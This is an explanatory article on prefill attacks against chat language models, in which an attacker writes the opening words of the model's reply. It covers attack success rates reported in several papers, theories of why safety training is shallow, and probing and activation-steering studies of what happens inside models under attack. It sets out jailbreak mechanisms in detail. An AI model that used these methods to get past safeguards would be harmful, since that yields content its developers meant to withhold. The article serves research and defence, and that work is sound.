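# Prefill attacks that move a language model from safe text to harmful text

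## What a prefill attack is

A prefill attack gets a language model to write material that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker sends a harmful request and also writes the opening words of the model's reply. The model continues from that opening much as it would from its own words. In the simplest version, the opening is a short phrase of agreement. In other versions, it begins with harmless text or a refusal and turns to the harmful subject later. Some attackers write a new opening for each request or each model. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on protecting downloadable models from tampering, notes that the attacker does not edit the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model computes.

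### How a chat model writes a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Such a model is called autoregressive because every token in the sequence becomes input to all the later steps. The calculation is the same whether the model generated a token or a person typed it.

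Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that chat models also only continue a sequence of tokens. The library turns the conversation into one sequence and inserts special markers to show whether each turn is the user's, the assistant's (the model's), or the system's, which contains general directions. Just before the reply, the software usually adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering.

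Without further training, a model would continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add refusal training. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes this as a phase of fine-tuning that guides the model towards replies people judge safe and towards declining requests that could do harm. It typically combines supervised fine-tuning with preference-based training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. In preference-based training, the developer adjusts the model towards replies that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate more highly.

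These refusals usually begin with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies began with one of two stock phrases. A Gemma 7B chat model from Google began with a single stock phrase in 96.7% of cases. They call the underlying weakness shallow alignment, meaning that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. If a refusal nearly always starts at the first token, an attacker who chooses the first tokens can replace the opening of the refusal.

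### Prefilling and its ordinary uses

A prefill is text that someone other than the model places at the start of the model's reply. The software puts this text into the assistant's turn and leaves the turn open, so the model continues from the last word instead of starting afresh. "Prefilling" also refers to a stage of computation in which the model processes its input and stores intermediate results for reuse. *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two senses, and only the first is relevant to these attacks.

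Programmers have good reasons to prefill replies. Someone who needs an answer in JSON, a format for structured data, can start the reply with the first characters of a JSON object, and the model will tend to complete the object without an introduction. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an earlier guide for users of its Claude models, recommended prefilling for JSON and XML output, for skipping preambles and for keeping a model in character during role-play. Huawei Cloud lists code completion, story writing and automatic email replies as uses. Anthropic's newer guide, *Prompting best practices*, mentions that people have also used prefills to resume interrupted replies and to avoid unnecessary refusals. Avoiding an unnecessary refusal this way is the same operation as the attack, applied to a request that the model should have answered anyway.

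### The attack in symbols

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, give a compact definition. Let $x$ be the request and $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the reply. Normally the model draws its first token from $P(\cdot \mid x)$, its second from $P(\cdot \mid x, y_1)$, and so on. In a prefill attack the attacker chooses a sequence of $k$ tokens, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and puts it where the first $k$ draws would have gone. The first token that the model itself contributes is then

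$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

The attacker does not change the function $P$, only the text it is conditioned on. An agreeable opening in that text makes a refusal less probable. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, restates the definition in terms of position in the whole sequence. If the reply begins at position $p$ and the prefill is $k$ tokens long, free generation begins at $p + k$. The prefill may be a handful of tokens or several sentences long, and the paper calls the longer kind a deep prefill.

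A toy example with invented numbers shows how much can hang on this. Suppose that a model, faced with a certain harmful request, opens with a refusal 98% of the time, and that after such an opening it goes on to give harmful content 1% of the time. In the other 2% of cases it opens compliantly, and then gives harmful content 95% of the time. The total risk is

$$0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.95 = 0.0098 + 0.0190 = 0.0288,$$

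or about 2.9%. An attacker who fixes a compliant opening removes the first branch altogether, and the risk becomes 95%, some 33 times higher, with no change to the model. Training has made this imaginary model safe by making compliant openings rare, and has done very little about what follows one. The 1% branch has its own interest, since it is the one that attackers try to enlarge when they use a safe opening (harmless text or a refusal ahead of the harmful part).

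The example simplifies in two ways. For one request and one exact string of tokens, the next-token probabilities are the same whether the model sampled the string or the attacker supplied it. But "a compliant opening" covers many strings, and the attacker may pick one that the model would hardly ever produce. The rate after that string could be well above or below 95%. Real measurements also average over many requests. On its own, a model probably produces compliant openings mostly for the milder requests, whereas an attacker can force one for the worst requests. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of a prefill directly.

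### Three kinds of access

Whether someone can write into the assistant's turn depends on how they access the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it themselves and put any text anywhere in its input. In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) specify that the attacker must be able to get a next-token prediction for any input. A user who runs the model can also switch off any filter outside it, as Struppek and colleagues point out, so the main remaining obstacle is the model's own training.

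A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and the provider decides what users may write into a reply. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documents a test feature that forces the reply to begin with text the user supplies, and Anthropic accepted prefills for its Claude models until the 4.6 generation. A provider that accepts prefills can still screen the request and the output. Li and colleagues attacked two Claude models with prefills that another model had refined over several rounds, and the replies often broke off after a few words. They thought a separate detector may have cut off the output. A low success rate on a hosted model may therefore be due as much to such a detector as to the model's own tendency to refuse.

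If a service doesn't let users write in the assistant's turn, an attacker can only imitate a prefill. The attacker puts the opening of the desired reply in the user's message and asks the model to begin with it or continue from it. In the notation above, the opening is now part of $x$. The model still samples its own first token, which can be the start of a refusal.

Li and colleagues compared prefilling a response with asking the model to start it a certain way. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of six hosted models, once with a fixed compliant opening as a prefill and once with an instruction at the end of the user's message to begin with a given opening. On DeepSeek V3, the prefill succeeded 57.11% of the time and the instruction 0.57%. The figures were 90.96% and 1.15% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 4.03% and 0.38% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which resisted both. A prefill of irrelevant text never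 succeeded more than 7.88% of the time on any of the six models, so the content of the opening matters as well as its position.

Attacks that use only the user's message can also succeed. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, over 50 requests, with an elaborate message that prescribed an opening for the reply among many other rules. That attack depended on the model's willingness to obey, whereas a true prefill supplies the first $k$ tokens whether or not the model would obey. A success rate from prefilling a downloaded model is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would fare on a service that does not let users write part of the reply. Nor does a failed attempt to imitate a prefill in the user's message reveal much about how the same model would respond to a true one.

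### How researchers count successes

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a reply that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Andriushchenko and colleagues define the judge as a function that takes the reply and the original request and returns yes or no. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored each reply from 1 to 10, and counted only a 10 as a yes.

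An attack success rate (ASR) means little without the rate for the same requests without the attack. Qi and colleagues call this baseline the harmfulness rate. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures the effect of a prefill by subtracting the compliance rate without it from the rate with it.

The number of attempts matters just as much. Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of prefill in five variants each, and their broadest measure counts an attack on a request as successful if any of the 115 attempts works. As a baseline, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. This baseline is necessary because even without a prefill, the toy model above, with its 2.9% risk per attempt, would produce harmful content at least once in 115 independent attempts with a probability of about 97%.

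Different judges can give very different success rates for the same attack. Vega and colleagues attacked Llama-2 7B and measured a 66% success rate using Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe text. When one of the researchers judged the replies by hand, the rate was 91%. The researchers suspected that Llama Guard gave too much weight to phrases of apology and refusal, even when harmful content appeared beside them. This would distort the results of any attack whose text includes a refusal. For one set of attacks on Claude 3 Haiku, Andriushchenko and colleagues report a success rate of 64% with GPT-4 as the judge and 24% with a simple rule. Results can also depend on what the judge reads. Struppek and colleagues showed their two judges the request and the model's continuation but not the prefill, so neither could count the attacker's words as part of the model's reply.

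A harmful reply also doesn't have to be useful. Vega and colleagues found it much harder to get high-quality replies than to get compliance, and some of their successes were vague or possibly wrong. Struppek and colleagues used a stricter standard. One of their judges rated how much a reply would help someone do harm, and they counted only replies that scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

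### The first attacks, 2023 to 2024

The idea began with prefix injection, an imitation of prefilling in which the user's message tells the model to start its reply with a given phrase. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described it in *Jailbroken* (July 2023), working with only a chat interface. They tested 32 harmful prompts and labelled every output by hand. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to seven prompts (22%), compared with 3% with no attack and 6% when the phrase was a neutral greeting. Claude v1.3 refused every time. Wei and colleagues argued that the model writes the phrase because it has learned to follow harmless-looking instructions, and then answers because refusals hardly ever follow such a phrase in its pretraining text.

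In December 2023, Vega and colleagues moved the opening into the assistant's turn and called this a priming attack. A helper model without safety training wrote an opening for each of 485 requests. Each opening broke off mid-sentence, on the theory that a model would be unlikely to change course from there. Without an attack, Llama Guard classified none of Llama-2 7B's replies as harmful. By the hand count, a bare phrase of agreement obtained harmful replies to 35% of the requests, and the longer openings raised that to the 91% already mentioned. On Vicuna, which had weaker defences, both methods obtained harmful replies to about 85% of the requests, by Llama Guard's count. Writing an opening took about a second, whereas earlier methods that used optimisation to search for an effective string could take an hour or two per request.

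In April 2024 Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on a hosted service and reported 100% success against every Claude model they tried, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later version of the paper. That figure comes from combining a prefill with the elaborate user message described above and repeated attempts, though people often quote it as a result for prefilling. The prefill alone, on a single attempt, succeeded on between 16% and 72% of requests, depending on the model. On Claude 3 Opus, the message alone succeeded on 0% of requests, the prefill alone on 64% and the two together on 76%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 48%, 36% and 100%. Claude 2.1 needed the most attempts, 100 per request, to reach the full score. That score is too high, because GPT-4, which graded the replies, gave top marks to some that only repeated the outline in the attacker's message with its blanks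 still empty.

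## Why refusal is concentrated at the start of a reply

The idea of shallow alignment comes from Qi and colleagues, who wanted to know where safety training changes a model's behaviour within a reply. They compared chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no safety training. Later researchers have mostly accepted their finding that the change is concentrated at the start of a reply, but have argued about its cause.

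### The measurements

The comparison needed harmful replies, which the chat models would not write. Qi and colleagues therefore used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused to answer their 330 harmful instructions. They gave a chat model and its base model the same instruction and the same first few tokens of the harmful answer, then compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token. They repeated this at each position, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

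$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Here $P$ is the chat model's probability distribution, $Q$ is the base model's, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. As a made-up example, suppose the chat model gives 98% to a refusing token and 2% to a compliant one, while the base model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is then about 1.48, using natural logarithms.

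For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Every position after the first followed harmful text, so the later part of the curve describes a model continuing from a long harmful prefill. There, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model that had never had safety training.

Qi and colleagues also gave the base models the opening of a refusal. With no opening, the Llama base model wrote harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. An apology alone cut both rates to about 14%, and an apology followed by the start of a refusal cut them to 2.1% and 1.0% respectively. People rarely begin a refusal and then comply, so the base models had presumably learned this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to produce the opening.

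For the third measurement, Qi and colleagues ran the attack itself, prefilling Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first tokens of each harmful answer and letting it continue. Without a prefill, the model gave harmful replies 0% of the time.

| Prefilled tokens | ASR | Average gain per added token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 51.5% | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 56.1% | 0.5 points |
| 40 | 57.0% | 0.05 points |

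The first five tokens account for about three quarters of the final rate. The rise between 20 and 40 tokens is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Even at 40 tokens, the chat model stayed below the 68.6% that its base model reached with no opening, so safety training may keep some influence further into the reply. Testing this would require comparing the two models after the same 40 tokens.

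To study how safety training can be undone, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions and answers. After six updates, the model's rate of harmful replies without a prefill had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions had changed most for the early tokens. They then repeated the full fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens much closer to their original values than those of later tokens. The harmful reply rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. The opening therefore largely controls whether an ordinary reply is harmful, although this experiment did not test what happens when an attacker supplies the opening.

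### What training leaves alone

Safety training can make harmful openings rare without changing what follows one, as with the invented model in the previous section. Qi and colleagues explain why the usual kinds of training do little to change the rest of the reply. People writing examples for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write replies that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference-based training, the model is rewarded for replies it has generated itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

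Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, add that developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its base model, to preserve its general abilities. Changing only a few early tokens keeps that penalty small. They also point out that the same refusing phrases earn a reward whatever the harmful request, so the model can learn one opening and reuse it. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (a different Qi), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trace part of the cause to the training data. In datasets that pair a preferred reply with a rejected one, what distinguishes the preferred reply often lies in its early tokens.

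### Autoregressive consistency

These explanations concern the examples and rewards. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that even training on a complete refusal mainly changes the beginning of a reply because of autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction its reply has already taken.

Their formal definition is much stricter than that description. A base model has autoregressive consistency on a dataset if, for every reply in it and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which

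$$p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{1:t}) > 1 - \epsilon.$$

Lyu and colleagues assume that, far enough into either a refusal or a harmful reply in the safety training data, the model is almost certain of the next token.

The argument then turns on gradients. A gradient measures how much a quantity changes when training makes a small adjustment to the model's weights. To predict a token, a model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely alter the result. Lyu and colleagues write $A$ for the matrix that records how each probability responds to each score, and show that its overall size satisfies

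$$\|A\|_F^2 \le 1 - p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{1:t})^2 < 1 - (1-\epsilon)^2 < 2\epsilon.$$

They also assume that the scores respond to changes in the weights by no more than a constant $C$. Multiplying the two limits gives

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{1:t})\|_F < C\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The table works this out for three values of $\epsilon$. Its last column replaces the general bound on $A$ with the exact size of $A$ when a single rival token has all the remaining probability.

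| $\epsilon$ | Next-token probability | Bound $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ | Limit with one rival token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.995 | $0.1C$ | $0.01C$ |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | $0.2C$ | $0.04C$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $1.0C$ | $0.5C$ |

When the next token is almost certain, its gradient must be small. The later tokens of a refusal therefore contribute little to each training update, which mainly makes the opening more likely. Predictions deep inside a harmful reply are equally hard to change, because they are also assumed to be almost certain. Lyu and colleagues prove that this pattern persists over many updates in both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They use the same idea to predict that a short harmful span could redirect a reply even after a long refusal.

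### How much of the theorem applies to real models

Lyu and colleagues measured how predictable later tokens are in two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could come next, but far below the near-certainty that the theorem requires. They present the result as a weaker form of their assumption.

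At a probability of 0.5, the bound's limit of $1.0C$ excludes nothing, because some algebra shows that the size of $A$ can never exceed 0.5, however the probability is spread over the vocabulary. The bound excludes some values only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.125, which means a next-token probability above 87.5%. An average of 0.5 may well include many tokens above that level, such as the second half of a common phrase. But the theorem needs every late token to be predictable, and an average of 0.5 means that many are not.

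A weaker version of the argument still holds. In supervised fine-tuning, a token's pull on the scores is between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. The range is 0.99 to 1.40 for a surprising first token with $p = 0.01$, and 0.50 to 0.71 for a later token with $p = 0.5$. The later token therefore has about half as much pull, a much smaller drop than the near-disappearance in the theorem.

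Refusals also contain many more late tokens than early ones. A hundred late tokens, each with half the effect of an early one, could outweigh five early tokens if their effects added up. They may not, because the middle of a refusal varies with the request while the opening hardly varies. Gu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began every refusal in a sample of harmful requests with the same token, and 96% of them with the same short phrase. Training on many such refusals would repeatedly push the model toward the same opening. The early tokens could then dominate even when the later ones are only moderately predictable, though this argument differs from the theorem's.

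Another limitation of the theorem is that it caps the size of each update in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so the weights can move only a limited distance in total. Lyu and colleagues prove that late predictions stay close to the base model's within that distance, but they assume that the early predictions become safe.

In the refusal-opening experiment, base models were very likely to keep refusing once a refusal had begun, and gave harmful replies in 1% to 16% of cases, depending on the model and the opening. But a model that is very likely to keep refusing can still phrase the next sentence in many ways. The evidence that the meaning stays consistent is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the exact tokens do, and the gradient bound depends on the exact tokens.

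### When the opening has already settled the outcome

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on predictable wording. It applies to training that gives each complete reply a harm score between 0 and 1, lowers the average score, and penalises the model for moving away from its base model.

Let $h_t$ be the average harm score of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is

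$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where Cov stands for covariance, the extent to which two quantities vary together. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance at that position is zero and training gets no signal from it. Young calls the point after which harm no longer depends on the remaining tokens the harm horizon. A refusal may continue in dozens of unpredictable ways, but if all of them are harmless, the choice between them makes no difference to the score.

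Real replies are unlikely to have such a sharp horizon, and Young's theory allows for that. It splits the variance of the harm score among the tokens according to how much each one reveals about the outcome. For example, the invented model from the previous section opened with a refusal 98% of the time. It went on to produce harm after 1% of refusals and 95% of compliant openings. The total variance is about 0.0280, and the opening accounts for 0.0173, or 62%. The later tokens share the remaining 38%. Young shows that the limit on a token's gradient shrinks with the square root of its share, so later tokens still have a signal, but a weaker one.

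On this account, more data or better optimisation would not produce deep alignment, because the shallow solution is the best one for the stated objective. Developers would have to change the objective, for instance by training models to return to refusing after harmful text. The conclusion depends on harm being settled early in the replies the model generates during training. If some replies turned harmful only near the end, their later tokens would get a training signal too. Young also treats the harm score as fixed and correct, whereas real training relies on an imperfect model of people's judgements. The theory does not cover methods that act on a model's internal activations.

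Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. This reasoning would apply to almost any training on text, so it does not by itself explain why refusal in particular stays near the beginning.

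This pattern may not depend on writing from left to right either. Diffusion language models start with blanks and can fill them in a different order. *A2D* (2025) repeats the KL comparison on LLaDA, a family of these models, following the order in which the model fills the blanks. Safety training again had its strongest effect on the first steps and a weaker one on later steps. Young's explanation could extend to these models if the first tokens they fill in determine whether the reply will be harmful, wherever those tokens are in the reply.

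### Newer models

The early measurements used models from 2023 and 2024, and later measurements show much the same pattern. Bach and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and found a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the reply and 0.5 later on. A four-token prefill succeeded 47.5% of the time. The later divergence is still well above zero, so the training had some effect later in the reply, even if it did not reliably bring the model back to refusing.

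Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a wider range of models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. With a prefill of 25 harmful tokens, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for stock phrases, so their figures show how often a model stopped refusing, which can differ from how often it gave harmful help. Still, the result for Claude suggests that developers can extend the protection somewhat further into a reply without making it hold at every depth.

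Some newer training methods change the pattern more. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent and write a decision before replying. They compared each trained model with its original version, using the same instructions. The divergence between the two was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded as the reply went on. The training had moved the critical point to a longer, more explicit stretch of text. Replacing the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the replacement.

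*SAVeR²* (2026) reports a deeper change from training models to consider safety in their reasoning, the working text that some models write before their final answer. On harmful requests, the trained models' divergence from the base model stayed high through the reasoning and the answer, while on general requests it stayed low. This is good evidence that shallow alignment is not inevitable in models that generate one token at a time.

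Divergence at later positions is weaker evidence that such a model would resist a prefill. Young points out that the model uses the same weights at every position in a reply, so training aimed at the opening can also shift later predictions. Those shifts may not make the model more likely to refuse after harmful text. A convincing test would measure both the divergence and the probability of returning to refusal at the same positions.

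*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, is similarly cautious about the wider claim that training after the base stage changes only a model's manner of responding. It finds that the evidence is compatible with a version of that claim in selected models and settings, but does not show that a model's core reasoning is always unchanged. Outside researchers often cannot make these measurements on the newest hosted models, because they rarely have access to the base model and may not be able to use prefills.

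## What happens inside the model during a prefill

When a prefill succeeds, the model may have stopped recognising that the request is harmful, or it may recognise the harm and continue anyway. "Recognise" here means only that the model's internal activations carry information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The replies can look the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the activations. Their results mostly favour the second explanation, although the signs of harm are clearer at some positions in the text than at others.

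### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called its activations, and the next layer takes them as input. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation for each token use information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from these activations. If $h$ stands for the activations, the probe computes

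$$s = g(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $g$ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. If each token had only two activations, the probe would amount to a straight line across a graph, with most of the harmful requests on one side. The weights also define a direction, because moving the activations along $w$ raises the score.

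A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that the model may not use that information, since activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing.

Researchers test whether information in the activations affects the output by changing the activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard technique, which overwrites some activations in one run of the model with activations saved from another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two unfinished sentences, one about the location of the Eiffel Tower and one about the location of the Colosseum. A researcher copies the activations at one layer and position from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those activations were enough to change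 it. A variant adds a chosen direction to the existing activations instead of overwriting them.

### The harm reading at the end of the prompt

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) used both kinds of method to study prefill attacks, mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. A short compliant prefill cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

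Kwon's probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply. Its AUC was 0.996, meaning a randomly chosen harmful request would outscore a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time. Requests that the model answered under attack averaged 0.975, compared with 0.966 for refused requests and 0.055 for harmless ones.

The prefill could not have changed these scores, because it comes after the prompt and tokens cannot attend to later ones. The activations at the end of the prompt are therefore identical with and without the attack. The probe shows that the model already had a strong harm signal before the reply began, and that the successful attacks were not limited to requests with a weak signal.

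The signal still had some influence when the prefill was milder. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the rest. The harm score predicted which requests it would refuse with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer, while the length of the request and its count of alarming words predicted refusals no better than chance. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a strong prefill overrides a signal that otherwise makes refusal more likely.

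The refusal rate also fell sharply in five other models, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (from 0.98 to 0.24) and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium (from 1.00 to 0.15).

Kwon's probe may have detected an upcoming refusal instead of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat markers, cluster by whether the model will refuse. Kwon read the activations at this later token. Because the model refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones, a probe could have scored well by predicting refusal.

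Two of Kwon's other results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model refused 59% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, yet the set's average harm score was only 0.225. SmolLM2 still gave an AUC of 0.990, even though it refused only 63% of harmful requests without any attack. A probe that could detect only whether the model had decided to refuse would have reached about 0.8. However, the probe was partly tuned to the style of its training examples, since it gave harmful requests from a different source an average score of only 0.49.

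Zhao and colleagues also tested the difference between the two signals by pushing the activations for harmless requests along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction, then asking the model whether the request could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction made the model answer that it could. Pushing along the refusal direction generally did not, although it does make models refuse harmless requests. Registering harm and refusing can therefore each happen without the other.

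### Restoring the signal during the reply

Kwon next added the harm direction to the activations during the attacked reply, to see at which positions this would bring refusal back. The experiment covered the prefill and the first 18 generated tokens, 22 positions in total. The first half was the prefill and about seven generated tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
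| Nowhere | 3% |
| First half | 42% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole stretch, at half strength | 0% |

Adding the signal to the first half worked as well as adding it throughout, while adding it later did almost nothing. The signal failed at half strength, which suggests that it has to pass a threshold at each position and that a weak signal does not accumulate over many tokens.

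Some of this effect comes simply from disturbing the model. In a related run, the harm direction restored refusal to 48%, while random directions of the same size restored it to 14% on average, with individual directions ranging from 0% to 60%. A more drastic intervention replaced all the activations at the start of the reply with the average for harmful requests. This raised refusal to 100%, but so did using the average for harmless requests, so the increase is not evidence of an effect specific to harm.

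The harm signal had a large effect only when it covered the attacker's prefill and several tokens after it. When Kwon added the signal only to tokens the model had generated, refusal reached 3% at most, compared with 57% in the same set of tests when the prefill was included. Adding it to the prefill and only the very start of the generated text gave 10%. The effect also depended on how firmly the prefill committed the model to answering. The signal restored refusal to 86% after a very short opening, but to between 6% and 12% after a longer and more explicit one.

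Adding a fuller version of the refusing state raised refusal more than adding the harm direction alone. Kwon averaged the model's activations over 260 requests, once while it was refusing and once under attack, and added the difference to the activations in the early part of its replies to 100 other requests. Refusal rose to 74%, while a random change of the same size left it at 0%. Adding the difference raised refusal of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. Refusal seems to depend on many features of the activations together, which is consistent with another result: disabling any one of the model's 336 attention heads, the units that carry out attention, did not reduce its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests.

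### Ordinary continuation or a suppressed safeguard

These experiments locate the failure but leave two explanations open. The prefill might suppress a safety mechanism that would otherwise stop the reply, or the model might just continue the prefill as it would any other text.

Kwon tested this by blocking attention from early generated tokens to the prefill, so that the model could no longer draw on it directly. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. In the chat model, blocking attention to the prefill raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%, while the rate was about 1% in the control. Blocking attention to the prefill later in the reply had almost no effect.

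Kwon then repeated the test on base models, which have no trained refusal mechanism. If the prefill worked mainly by suppressing that mechanism, cutting attention to the prefill should have made little difference in these models. The table shows the share of replies with harmful content.

| Model | No cut | Attention to prefill cut | Same amount cut elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
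| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Harmful content fell by 39 percentage points in the smaller base model and 38 in the larger one, slightly more than in the chat model. The prefill's influence therefore doesn't depend on acting on a safety mechanism. This supports ordinary continuation as the main explanation, in line with the idea of autoregressive consistency. Safety training mainly affects what happens once the prefill's influence is broken. The chat model then sometimes refuses, while the base model's text becomes aimless.

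A small part of the effect seems specific to safety training. When Kwon blocked attention to the prefill, the model became less likely to continue complying. Words that begin a refusal gained probability equal to 24% of that loss in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. This could mean that a suppressed safeguard was recovering, or just that refusal is the chat model's next most likely response, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

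The comparison is also limited because the base models received plain text without chat markers. The block also came too late to affect the first generated token, which the model computes from the last token of the prefill. The test therefore shows more about how a prefill keeps a harmful reply going than about how it starts one.

### Signals along the prefill

Kwon's probe took its reading before the prefill began. *J-Anchor* follows the signals through the prefill and into the text the model generates afterwards. It measures them with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a given set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either at that point or later in the text. The researchers compiled one list of words associated with refusal and another associated with harmfulness, then used the lens to find the corresponding directions in the activations.

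At each token they measured how closely the activations, $h$, aligned with each direction. They called this alignment $c$, and compared it with readings from 500 harmless prompts and their replies:

$$z = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the alignment in the harmless examples. A score of 0 equals the harmless mean, and a score of 2 is two standard deviations above it.

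The refusal and harmfulness signals both weakened as the prefill went on. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level of harmless text. The harmfulness signal fell less and stayed above that level while the model generated the rest of the reply. The researchers call this pattern refusal-state erosion. The refusal signal recovered more strongly during generation when an attack failed than when it succeeded. The paper plots the decline as a curve but gives no statistics on its size or how much it varied between requests.

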